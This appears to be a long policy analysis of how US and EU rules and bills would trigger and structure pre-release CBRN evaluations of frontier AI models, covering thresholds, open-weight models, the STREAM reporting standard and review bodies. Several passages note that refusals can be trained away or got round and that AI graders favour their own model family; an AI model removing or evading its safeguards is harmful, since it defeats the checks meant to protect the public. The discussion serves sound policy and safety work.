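In October the technology investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, criticized a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The draft classifies models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. Sacks wrote that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

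A fixed threshold would cover more developers each year, as more companies become able to afford training models above it. It seems unlikely to cover most of Silicon Valley, because most start-ups build on other companies' models and never train a large one. The burden on those that do could still be serious. A full CBRN assessment requires scarce specialists, and a firm with thirty employees might spend a good part of its budget showing that its model has no dangerous capabilities. Reviewers would then have to read the results, leaving them less time for submissions about more dangerous models.

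Trade groups add that companies should not have to follow different rules in each state. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on the association's own assumptions. Most of it is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so it doesn't show what a CBRN submission would cost.

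Legislators usually respond to objections about burden by giving small developers lighter duties or none. Dean Ball, a policy analyst now at OpenAI, wrote a draft statute that places duties only on the largest firms. This exempts start-ups and other small companies, even if they have a dangerous model.

### Training compute

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds 10^25. The threshold in California's SB 53 is ten times higher, at 10^26. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for laboratory staff, describes New York's law as much the same as California's. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also uses 10^26, although a typesetting error makes it read as ten times 26.

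Compute is a convenient trigger because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both apply once a large training run has started, so developers have time to plan the tests. Models trained with more compute have also generally been more capable.

A fixed compute threshold can become too narrow and too broad at the same time. It becomes too narrow because developers keep finding ways to reach a given ability with less compute, such as improving their methods or training a small model on a larger one's answers. If, for illustration, the compute needed fell by two-thirds each year, an ability that first appeared in a model trained with 4×10^26 operations would be within reach of a 10^26 model after about 15 months, and of a 10^25 model in under three and a half years. The threshold becomes too broad because computing also gets cheaper,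 so more companies exceed it with models that are no longer unusual.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favours transparency duties partly because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. The same reasoning counts against fixing a threshold permanently in a statute, and the laws differ in how easily officials can change theirs:

- In the EU, the Commission can amend the threshold, designate a model below it as posing systemic risk, or exempt a model above it.
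- In California, a state department is to recommend changes each year from 2027, but the legislature has to enact them.
- Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, any change to the compute threshold would need Congress's approval, according to Biometric Update.
- Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary of commerce for AI security could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

The FRONTIER Act's restriction seems to be a mistake. The bill directs the under secretary to choose thresholds that cover the models presenting catastrophic risk and to account for more efficient algorithms. But if those algorithms made models dangerous at 5×10^25 operations, the under secretary would have no power to include them.

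### Revenue and development spending

A revenue threshold mostly identifies which developers can afford to comply. SB 53 applies its stricter duties, including publishing a safety framework, only to developers whose gross revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The FRONTIER Act has three tiers. It counts the total revenue and AI development spending of a company and its affiliates over the preceding 36 months, measured on the first day of each month.

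| Tier | Training compute | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | No minimum | No minimum | Public report on each new or substantially modified model; incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | The above, plus a published framework, a yearly compliance audit, registration and summaries of risks from internal use |
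| Very large frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The above, plus continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

Revenue of $50 million over three years is less than $17 million a year, so for most companies the spending condition would determine whether they count as large. Outsiders would judge whether a company manages its risks adequately only in the top tier. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) named OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as the companies facing twice-yearly audits under the June draft, and the top tier is presumably meant for a similar handful. Trahan's revision may change the tiers.

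A company enters the upper tiers only if it meets both financial conditions. A laboratory that had spent $12 billion on research but had only $40 million in revenue, because it had barely begun selling anything, would therefore be in the lowest tier. Its public report would have to include the risk assessments it had conducted under its framework, but the bill requires no framework in that tier, so the laboratory could comply without having assessed any risks.

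In May, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed mandatory reviews that would avoid this gap. CNA reported that the reviews would apply to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on compute to train frontier models, or that earn at least $500 million a year from AI products and services. The laboratory would almost certainly qualify through its spending.

The ATOMIC Act, a bipartisan bill under which the Department of Energy's laboratories would test models for nuclear risks, would determine which companies are covered by their spending alone. It would cover any company that has invested at least $2 billion in AI over the past five years, according to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*.

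Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed charter system uses company valuation instead. AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval to operate, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new federal authority. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that her framework does not define "AI company". Valuation is also a poor guide to CBRN risk because it changes with investor sentiment.

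Financial thresholds become outdated, much as compute thresholds do. As training gets cheaper, a developer can build an equally capable model while staying below a spending threshold, while inflation and market growth push ordinary companies above it. A revenue threshold can also miss a company that trains a dangerous model well before it sells much.

### Measured capability

Only a capability trigger is tied directly to the danger, because it depends on what the model can do. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would have the Commerce Department designate the models that meet capability thresholds. Their developers would then report dangerous capabilities and incidents, including CBRN threats (Gladewater Mirror, *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*). The classified cyber benchmark in the June executive order is also a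 capability trigger.

Nobody knows whether a model qualifies until someone has tested it, so a developer could avoid the duty by testing superficially or not at all. Moran's bill sets a deadline of seven days after a developer discovers dangerous activity, so a developer that never looks for such activity is unlikely to trigger it.

A two-stage rule would address most of these problems. Every developer above a fairly low compute threshold would run a standard screening exam, with set requirements for how to elicit the model's capabilities. Only developers whose models scored above a certain level would have to make a full submission. The main weakness of such an exam is that a high score does not prove real uplift, but this matters less when the score only decides who gets a closer look.

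Congress could also let officials choose the trigger. The American AI Security Act, which would require the NSA to review models before release, would have the Commerce Department define the covered models by regulation, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Officials could update such a definition quickly, but an administration that disliked the law could write it so narrowly that it covered almost no models.

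A capability threshold still works when training becomes cheaper, because a model with the dangerous ability is covered however little it cost to train. The tests become less useful over time, though, because questions leak into training data and a test cannot distinguish between models once most of them score near the top.

The baseline of publicly available help can also shift as new models are released. If a public chatbot already explains something dangerous, the next developer can claim that its own model adds nothing. The FRONTIER Act rules out this argument because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes publicly accessible information only when that information is available from a source other than a foundation model.

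### Three invented developers

Consider how these rules would treat three invented developers, each of which releases its model in both the EU and the United States:

- A large company trained its model with 4×10^26 operations. Over three years it had $9 billion in revenue and spent $15 billion on AI development.
- An open-weight developer used 8×10^25 operations and has $30 million in revenue.
- A university trained a model on biological sequences with 2×10^24 operations.

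| Rule | Large company | Open-weight developer | University |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | No |
| California SB 53 | Yes, stricter tier | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Yes, top tier | No | No |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation's proposal | Yes | Borderline | No |
| ATOMIC Act | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Capability trigger for help to novices | If it passes the threshold | If it passes the threshold | Very unlikely |
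| Capability trigger for help to experts | If it passes the threshold | If it passes the threshold | If it passes the threshold |

The large company exceeds every compute and financial threshold. The open-weight developer falls outside SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act because it used slightly less than 10^26 operations, so its low revenue does not matter. Its compute is eight times the EU threshold. The AI Act relaxes some duties for free and open-source models, but not for those with systemic risk.

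Under Americans for Responsible Innovation's proposal, whether a model is covered depends on the price of computing. If each chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second, the training run takes about 56 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $111 million, just over the $100 million threshold if the whole run falls within one year. At $1 an hour, the same model would cost about $56 million and would not be covered.

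A capability trigger could cover the open-weight developer despite its size, and could exempt the large company from full submissions for models that showed little capability in screening. Whether it covered the university would depend on which ability the test measures. A biological-sequence model produces sequences rather than advice, so an exam written for chatbots would be uninformative, but testing whether the model helps trained biologists with dangerous work might reveal a great deal.

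At the illustrative rate above, a developer in two years could match the large company's model in the table with about 4×10^25 operations, which is below both American compute thresholds. Matching the open-weight model would take about 9×10^24 operations, which is below the EU's threshold as well.

### Open-weight models

The most worrying result in the table is that SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would miss the open-weight developer. A company that hosts its own model can add filters, close accounts or withdraw the model. An open-weight developer cannot recall its model once people have copies of the weights, and someone with modest skill can train the model to stop refusing requests. The duty to submit therefore has to apply before release, and reviewers have to judge the model as though it had no safeguards.

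Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four months. If that holds for biology, which it may not, an ability that a closed developer filters today will be available unfiltered in open-weight models in about four months. A rule limited to the largest companies would give little protection after that.

Revenue thresholds are especially unsuitable for open-weight developers, which may earn very little from the models they give away. The case for leniency is that open models let outside researchers study AI and let small firms build on it, and that only the largest companies could afford a heavy review. That is a good reason to keep the screening exam cheap, but it does not justify an exemption, because the duty would fall once, on whoever trained the model, and not on the thousands who download it.

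Some bills address open release. The FRONTIER Act lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", so a company that sold access to a frontier model and later published its weights could owe a new report. Senator Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act would require developers to give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before introducing the model into commerce, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). The fine would be at least $100,000 for each day the model remains available without compliance. For an open-weight model, the fine might never stop, because the developer cannot withdraw copies that others have downloaded.

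### Foreign developers

The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. The FRONTIER Act would cover developers operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", which should include a Chinese company with American users. In practice, a regulator can do little to compel a company with no staff or assets in the country, and the company's own government might forbid disclosure. Domestic developers can then complain, with some justification, that they face a delay their foreign rivals avoid.

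If a foreign developer publishes its model's weights, a government can test the model itself. CAISI evaluated the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in 2025 without needing its cooperation, though not mainly for weapons risks. Testers who have the weights can train the model to stop refusing requests, so they can draw out more of its capabilities than ordinary customers could. But they don't get the developer's own results or a record of its training data, and they can start only after the release. Their findings can help a government prepare for misuse but cannot stop the model from spreading. If the developer doesn't publish the weights, the government may be able to buy access to the model, but its safeguards will interfere with the test.

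MeriTalk reports that the China FIREWALL Act would bar Chinese open-weight models from federal devices. That may protect government data, but it would do nothing about CBRN misuse, because a terrorist would probably use a non-federal device.

### Specialised biological models

Lowering the compute threshold would not by itself cover the university's model, because the laws are written for general-purpose systems. The EU definition, which Kodama and Chen quote, requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. The FRONTIER Act covers only models with broad training data, general output and many possible uses. A model that works only with biological sequences probably meets neither definition.

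Biden's 2023 order set a general threshold of 10^26 operations and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. The university's model is 20 times over the lower threshold. But the order required "companies" to report, so a university might have argued that it did not have to.

Whether to restore a provision like this depends on who could misuse such models. They offer little to a novice, who would not know what to ask for or what to do with the output. They matter more for the kind of risk Anthropic's CB-2 threshold describes, in which a capable team lacks rare expertise. A general-purpose model that can operate specialised tools might also let less skilled people use them. The FRONTIER Act could cover that combination, because it excludes harm from a frontier model working with other software only if the frontier model did not materially contribute to the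 harm.

Most biological models are useful and harmless, and the laboratories that build them rarely have compliance staff. A narrow trigger based on training data would probably suit them better than one based on compute alone. For example, developers could be required to run a short screening test only on models trained on sequences from viruses that infect people. This trigger would not weaken as training became cheaper. However, a developer could leave out the sensitive data, and someone else could add it after release.

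### Companies that alter someone else's model

A firm that downloads an open-weight model can train it on new data or remove its refusals for a tiny fraction of the original training cost. Under the Commission's guidelines, the firm generally takes on a provider's duties if it modifies the model using more than a third of the original training compute, which is about 2.7×10^25 operations for the open-weight model in the example. Removing refusals takes far less, so the EU rule would miss most of the modifications that matter for CBRN.

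Ball does the opposite, treating anyone who fine-tunes a model or substantially modifies its weights as the developer of the new version. His limit on company size keeps this from burdening start-ups.

The FRONTIER Act is unclear about whether it covers firms that fine-tune another developer's model. Its compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On one reading, a two-person firm that fine-tuned a published model trained with 4×10^26 operations would become a frontier developer and have to publish a report. On another, only the firm's own computing counts, and it would not have to. Sacks's complaint about start-ups, made about a different bill, would be a strong objection under the first reading.

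The original developer is usually better placed to deal with cheap alterations. Before releasing the weights, it can fine-tune the model itself and include the results in its submission, so reviewers need not examine every altered copy. The FRONTIER Act takes a similar approach to hosted models, listing a new fine-tuning feature as another example of a substantial modification. A company that adds a large amount of biological data to someone else's model has made a change the original developer could not fully test, so it should have to make its own submission.

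## Specifying what is submitted and when

If a rule requires only "results", a developer can comply by sending one score per test, which is of very little use to a reviewer. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its model o3 had scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The older model o1 had also scored 59%, which suggested no improvement in virology, but OpenAI had used a format in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. When SecureBio later tested both models in a harder format that required them to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

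Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) use this case in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* to show how much a test's format can matter. OpenAI was not being deceptive, since it stated the format it had used and SecureBio published its recommended method only afterwards. But anyone who saw only the two scores would have missed a real improvement.

To interpret a score, a reviewer needs to know which threat the test concerns, what the questions are like, which version of the model was tested, and which safeguards were active. The reviewer also needs to know how hard the testers tried, how well people do on the same questions, how much of the score could be due to chance, and what score would have changed the company's decision.

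### The STREAM criteria

The most detailed list of such fields is STREAM, a reporting standard developed with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025, *STREAM (ChemBio)*). It covers chemical and biological benchmarks, meaning exams and automated tasks with fixed questions and scoring. It does not fully cover human trials or expert red teaming, and it leaves out radiological and nuclear tests. It has 28 criteria in six groups. Some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so a test with one kind of grader has to meet at most 23.

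The first group has three criteria, all about the threat. The developer describes the kind of person it is worried about and the ability that would help them. It states which scores would show that the model has or lacks that ability, and whether it chose those scores before testing. It also gives one example question with an answer and says whether the example is typical. The second criterion matters most because many tests are informative in only one direction. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, a score below the novices' 60% on an easy multiple-choice test is strong evidence that a model lacks expert troubleshooting ability, while a higher score is only minor evidence that the model has this ability.

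Nine criteria concern how the developer built and marked the test. A report that meets them gives the number of questions, the answer format, the scoring method, and who wrote and checked the answer key. If people marked the answers, it describes the markers, how they worked and how often they agreed. If an AI model did the marking, it names the model, describes its instructions and states whether anyone compared its marks with an expert's, because automated graders have been known to favour answers from their own family of models. The number of questions matters because scores on short tests are less precise. Anthropic's private test of bioweapons knowledge for Claude Opus 4 had 33 questions, so a score of 60% would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way.

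The three elicitation criteria cover the exact model version tested and how it differs from the released one; the safeguards active during the test and any attempts to get round them; and the testers' prompts, tools, extra training and computing limits. A reviewer should want results with and without safeguards, because removing them usually reveals more of what a model can do, but the training that removes refusals can also damage the model. On two of OpenAI's tests, the safeguarded version of o1 scored higher.

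Three more criteria cover performance: the average or best score, the uncertainty and number of runs, and the results under other test conditions. The best score matters because a single dangerous answer may be enough to do harm.

Five criteria cover baselines. A developer that compared the model with people reports who they were, how they scored, and what time, resources and incentives they had. Developers benefit from motivating these people well, because a poorly motivated group makes the model look more dangerous than it is. A developer without a human baseline explains why and offers another comparison, often an earlier model. McCaslin and colleagues warn that this can have a ratcheting effect, in which each model looks acceptable beside a slightly weaker one while the absolute danger rises. That concern could be raised about Anthropic's CB-2 finding for Opus 5.5, which relied on the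 findings for Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.

The last five criteria concern interpretation, and a developer can meet them once for all its tests. It states its conclusion and the evidence that counted most, what results would have changed that conclusion, how the model might improve over the next three to six months, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and whether they disagreed. For open-weight models, the forecast must extend 12 to 24 months ahead.

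STREAM is a standard for public reports, but it lets a developer withhold a sensitive detail if an independent body receives the detail and vouches for it in the report. A compulsory scheme could divide the fields roughly as follows.

| Subject | Suitable for publication | Confidential submission only |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Type of person, ability tested, scores that would settle the question | Particular agents or steps that worry the developer most |
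| Questions | Number, format, one redacted example | Full questions and answers |
| Marking | Markers' qualifications, method, rate of agreement | Answer key, and any marking instructions that contain answers |
| Model and safeguards | Version, active safeguards, hours spent trying to get round them | Methods that succeeded |
| Elicitation | Kinds of tools and prompts, staff time, computing limits | Prompts and training data that brought out dangerous abilities |
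| Performance | Averages, best scores, uncertainty, number of runs | The dangerous answers, and scores broken down by weapon-related step |
| Baselines | Participants' qualifications, scores and working conditions | Answers that contain hazardous details |
| Interpretation | Conclusion, decision rule, forecast, time allowed, existence of disagreement | Tests too sensitive to describe, and the technical substance of a dispute |

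Most of the fields are safe to publish, so a developer can't plausibly cite national security as a reason to omit a margin of error. But the questions and the elicitation methods are in the confidential column, and a reviewer needs them to tell whether the test was any good.

STREAM measures only the quality of reporting, so a useless test would get full marks if the developer described it perfectly. It also grades each reported test separately, so a developer could raise its average by leaving out the tests it had documented badly. A law that adopted STREAM would have to prevent this.

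### What published reports left out

Reed and two colleagues used STREAM to assess OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. For most tests, two of the reviewers independently marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. All three then settled disagreements together and invited the companies to object. Inviting objections was a useful check because the reviewers had all helped to write STREAM.

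They found that 16 of 23 criteria were at least partly satisfied, and eight fully, when each criterion was judged by its best reporting anywhere in the three reports. Scores for single tests were much lower. OpenAI's reporting at least partly satisfied 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best-reported test satisfied 11 of 23 at least partly, and Google DeepMind's satisfied 5 of 19.

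For the virology test, Google DeepMind gave margins of error but no human scores, while the other two companies gave human scores but no margins of error. Google DeepMind's chart showed only that Gemini 2.5 Pro had improved on earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to the chart, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest, although the experts had taken the harder format of the virology test.

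None of the reports gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or the results that would have disproved its conclusion about the model's abilities. Companies might have left out the first two for fear of helping attackers, but they could have published the third without revealing any biology. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether a company decided what a score meant after seeing it.

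These figures describe practice before STREAM existed, at three companies that were more open than most. They are too old to show how well companies report now, but they suggest that companies free to choose what they report will omit different things, which makes their results hard to compare.

### Three depths of submission

A law could ask for a summary, a full report, or the raw transcripts together with access to the model.

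A summary gives the scores and the conclusion. The reviewer can check that the developer reported on time and that the conclusion is at least consistent with the scores. A leaked summary exposes little, and a small company can write one in a day or two. The version of the FRONTIER Act that the U.S. House of Representatives published in July calls for this level of detail on the risks of internal use.

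A full report would contain the STREAM fields, including the confidential ones. It would let a reviewer find a weak baseline, a test with too few questions or a decision rule that the developer changed afterwards. The reviewer would still have to trust the developer's account of what happened during the test. A leak would reveal the questions and the elicitation methods, which could help attackers and competitors.

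The FRONTIER Act partly does this by requiring a developer that redacts its public report to send the under secretary of commerce an unredacted copy. The government then sees what the developer redacted, but not what it left out of the report.

Transcripts let a reviewer look for correct answers that the grader marked wrong, refusals that the developer counted as inability, and tools that crashed during the test. Access to the model lets the reviewer rerun the test or try better prompts. Transcripts and model access are also the most dangerous material to hand over, because they include the harmful answers and perhaps a version of the model that will produce more of them.

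In the virology case, a summary would have contained two identical scores. An expert reading a full report would have learned that both models were tested in the easier format and might have reached its ceiling. Only someone with access to the models could have tested them in the harder format and found the improvement, as SecureBio did.

The FRONTIER Act would entitle the verification organisations that assess the largest developers to access unredacted materials, records, staff and systems. These organisations would have to disclose any important limit on that access in their reports. According to MeriTalk, the American AI Security Act would give the NSA access to the model and to information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans.

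Submitting more material isn't always more useful. The U.S. Senate text of the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act calls for detailed information about a model's training and architecture. Architecture is among a developer's most valuable secrets, and it reveals very little about whether the model can help a novice make a weapon.

The best default is probably for developers to submit a full report for every model that needs a submission, and to provide transcripts and model access whenever the reviewer asks. The reviewer should also choose a random sample of transcripts after the report arrives, because a developer could pick only the reassuring ones.

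### The incentive not to test

All of this assumes the developer ran the test. If developers must report results but don't have to run tests, as under Biden's 2023 order, they can avoid the burden of reporting by not testing.

Suppose a trial costs $500,000 and has a one-in-five chance of a worrying result. That result would cost the developer $30 million in delayed sales and $10 million in expected legal claims. The trial would then cost $8.5 million on average, while skipping it would cost nothing.

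In practice, companies have other reasons to test. The large ones did so before any law required it, and releasing a model that helped someone kill thousands of people would harm a company far more than a delay would. Companies are unlikely to stop testing altogether, but the incentive to test less is more likely to affect tests they could reasonably run or skip, such as an expensive trial for a mid-sized model or two more weeks of elicitation after a comfortably low first score.

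In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) found several disincentives to telling the government about dangerous AI capabilities. They proposed a government coordinator that would receive evidence of these capabilities from developers and other finders and pass it to agencies able to respond. They based the proposal on the system through which security researchers privately report software flaws.

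Vague definitions make the problem worse because they can lead companies to report too much or too little. A company that fears being punished for not reporting may report everything and overwhelm the coordinator. O'Brien and colleagues point to recent trouble at the CyberTipline, which receives reports of child sexual abuse material. A company that fears the law won't protect a report may instead say nothing. Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed brought up the vague definitions unprompted.

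Their proposal deals better with developers' reluctance to report findings than with their reluctance to look for them. They explicitly leave aside evaluation quality and assume suitable techniques exist. But they also ask Congress to fund government capacity to run or audit evaluations, which would make the developer's choices matter less.

Safe harbours, which Kolt and colleagues suggested, would remove only part of the cost of a bad result. In the example above, full protection from legal claims would cut the average cost of the trial from $8.5 million to $6.5 million, but skipping the trial would still be cheaper. The protection should cover only the act of reporting a result within days of learning it. If it also covered the harm that follows when a company releases the model anyway, companies could gain immunity by filing a form.

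Requiring a minimum set of tests addresses the problem directly, because a developer that skips one breaks the law. A strong and common objection is that fixed tests become less informative over time. Developers can train models to do well on known tests, and McCaslin and colleagues note that scores on many benchmarks are already near their ceiling, which can be well below 100% if the answer key contains mistakes. A statute that named the best tests of 2025 would now require some that give a reviewer almost no information.

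Congress should name the abilities to be tested in the statute and let an agency choose the tests. For example, it could require developers to test whether their models can help troubleshoot laboratory work, with a minimum standard of elicitation. The agency would then choose the questions, keep some of them secret and replace them when they no longer measured the ability well. The FRONTIER Act is a possible route because it requires the under secretary to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and review them at least once a year. But those requirements bind only large developers.

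Developers should also have to register each CBRN evaluation before starting it, as researchers do with clinical trials. This would stop a company from abandoning a test that was going badly and leaving it out of the submission. Registration might slightly discourage optional tests, which is another reason to have a compulsory minimum. That minimum is the most important of these measures, and liability protection is worth adding mainly because it makes companies less nervous about running optional tests.

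### When the submission is due

An early submission gives officials more time to respond, but it describes a less finished model. O'Brien and colleagues want defenders to have as much time as possible before an ability becomes public. But McCaslin and colleagues warn that early versions of a model are often less capable than the released version, so a reassuring early result may not hold at release.

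The voluntary pre-release review in Trump's June 2026 order lasts up to 30 days. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), advised developers to consider planning for this period in their release schedules.

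The American AI Security Act would require a 30-day review, with one possible 30-day extension. It covers help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons and with cyberattacks. Neither MeriTalk nor New Jersey 101.5 lists nuclear weapons among the Act's subjects. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. That protects companies from a slow agency, but an understaffed agency would approve models by default.

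Thirty days is probably enough to read a full report, question the developer and rerun the automated tests, but probably not to recruit specialists for new red teaming, let alone run a laboratory trial. The developer therefore has to finish any red teaming and laboratory trials before submitting. The thirty days should start only when the submission is complete, because otherwise a company could send half the evidence on the first day and the rest on the twenty-ninth.

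The FRONTIER Act requires a public report before or at deployment. A report published on release day helps with comparing companies and planning a response to misuse, but it comes too late to affect the release or, for an open-weight model, to prevent misuse. A developer that deploys a model confidentially for security reasons can postpone publication, but it must give the under secretary the report by the time that deployment begins.

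**At intervals.** Large developers would also have to summarise the risks of internal use every three months, or on another schedule agreed with the under secretary, and the verification organisations would report at least every six months. Regular reports help reveal slow changes, such as safeguards that a company has gradually relaxed, but they can easily miss a particular model. A developer could start using one internally the day after filing a summary and release it two months later, before the next was due.

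**After substantial changes.** Both bills require something new after a substantial modification, but it is hard to decide what counts as substantial. Better tools can raise a model's performance without any change to its weights, and people often find such improvements after release. The FRONTIER Act leaves the criteria to the under secretary. One workable approach would be to have the developer rerun the automated tests after every significant update and make a new submission if a score rises by more than the margin of error or crosses a threshold in the decision rule. The developer should compare each score with the one in the last full submission, not the one from the last update, because otherwise small gains could add up without triggering a new submission.

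**Before internal deployment.** The SAFE AI Act would put government testing at this point. The argument for testing this early is weaker for CBRN than for loss of control, because the main CBRN worry is misuse by outsiders. But a thief or a malicious employee could misuse a model months before release, and an early warning gives health and security agencies those months to prepare. A full submission would waste effort on a model that is still changing, so a short notice with the results of a screening exam should be enough.

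Neither bill sets a reporting deadline that starts when a developer gets a worrying test result. The FRONTIER Act requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but a worrying test result is not an incident. A developer that learned in March that its model had crossed a CBRN threshold could wait until a July release to report it. Applying the 72-hour limit to such results would close that gap, provided that the tests were also required. Otherwise, the limit would give developers another reason not to run them.

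### A completed submission

The following submission concerns an invented benchmark called Failed Protocols. The developer submits the report on 18 June 2027, leaving 32 days for review before the model's planned release on 20 July. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat | People with at most an undergraduate science degree who want to make a known biological weapon; the test measures expert-level troubleshooting |
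| Questions | 200 short-answer questions, all used; each describes a failed laboratory procedure and asks for the fault and a workable fix |
| Main limitation | Harmless organisms only; written advice, not manual skill |
| Answer key | Two virologists wrote 212 questions; two others checked them and removed 12 |
| Decision rule, filed 3 May | Applies to the highest average under any condition. Below 35%: ability ruled out. From 35% to just under 55%: expert red teaming before release. 55% or more: stronger safeguards before release |
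| Versions | Release version; same model with safeguards removed |
| Elicitation | Three researchers for four weeks, 480 hours in total; literature search and calculator |
| Runs | Five per condition, giving 1,000 answers each |
| Score, release version | 24% (18 to 30); the model refused 54% of questions |
| Score, no safeguards or tools | 47% (40 to 54) |
| Score, no safeguards, with tools | 54% (47 to 61); best run 57% |
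| Novice baseline | 24 science graduates with internet access but no AI: 31% (27 to 35) |
| Expert baseline | 16 virologists with the same resources: 61% (55 to 67) |
| Baseline conditions | 40 randomly chosen questions each, eight hours, bonuses for high scores |
| Marking | An AI model marked every answer. Experts re-marked 300 from the condition with tools and agreed on 276. They accepted 18 answers that the AI had rejected and rejected 6 that it had accepted |
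| Conclusion | 54% falls in the middle band; the developer will run expert red teaming and keep its standard safeguards |
| Time and disagreement | 14 days to consider results; two of seven assessors wanted stronger safeguards immediately |
| Forecast | Better tools could add 5 to 8 points within six months |
| Confidential annex | Questions, answer key, prompts and the 300 re-marked answers |

The decision rule's cut-offs are the top of the novices' baseline range (35%) and the bottom of the experts' (55%).

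A company that wanted to look safe could publish the release version's 24% score alone. That version answered only 46% of the questions and was right on about 52% of those. Its low score comes from the refusals, and anyone who got past them would have a model about as capable as the one without safeguards.

The marking entry matters even more, because in the sample of 300, the AI grader wrongly rejected 12 more answers than it wrongly accepted, which lowered the score by about 4 points. Correcting for that raises the model's score from 54% to about 58%. The sample is small, so the true correction could be from about 1 to 7 points, but nearly all of that range puts the model at 55% or higher. So under the rule it filed in May, the developer should apply the stronger safeguards before release.

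## Choosing and staffing the body that reviews the results

In the Failed Protocols submission, experts overruled the AI grader on 24 answers, and those answers determined which safeguards the model needed. A reviewing body would need a virologist to check them and someone who tests AI models for a living to judge whether four weeks of elicitation was enough. It may also need access to secret intelligence to find out whether any real group wants the help that the test measures. Few people would trust the review if the reviewer hoped to work for the developer next year.

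Reviewing the results competently requires knowledge of weapons-relevant biology, chemistry and nuclear science; skill in testing AI models; access to classified threat information; and independence from the companies and from politicians who want a particular answer. Hardly anyone has all four. The scientific knowledge alone covers several specialisms, since a person who understands warheads may know nothing about toxins. No existing institution has all four either, so legislators have to decide which gaps the receiving body can fill by borrowing from other institutions.

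### CAISI and the TRAINS taskforce

CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models by agreement with developers, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The total includes evaluations on other subjects, such as hacking, so the number of CBRN evaluations could be much smaller.

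Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July, describes CAISI's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who previously led work on aligning models at OpenAI. But this talent is in AI, and CAISI gets most of its weapons knowledge from outside, through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which it chairs.

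The Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health founded TRAINS in November 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* adds that more than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026. The members develop tests together and jointly red-team for all four kinds of CBRN weapon, among other threats. This is close to the right mix of people, but the members only lend their experts, and no statute obliges an agency to release a virologist for a month whenever a submission arrives.

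The administration has since renamed CAISI. Its current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives it the lead on unclassified evaluations and, like Lutnick's 2025 instructions, does not list nuclear weapons among its priorities. The office is also charged with guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation, so it might hesitate to publish a finding that foreign regulators could use against an American company.

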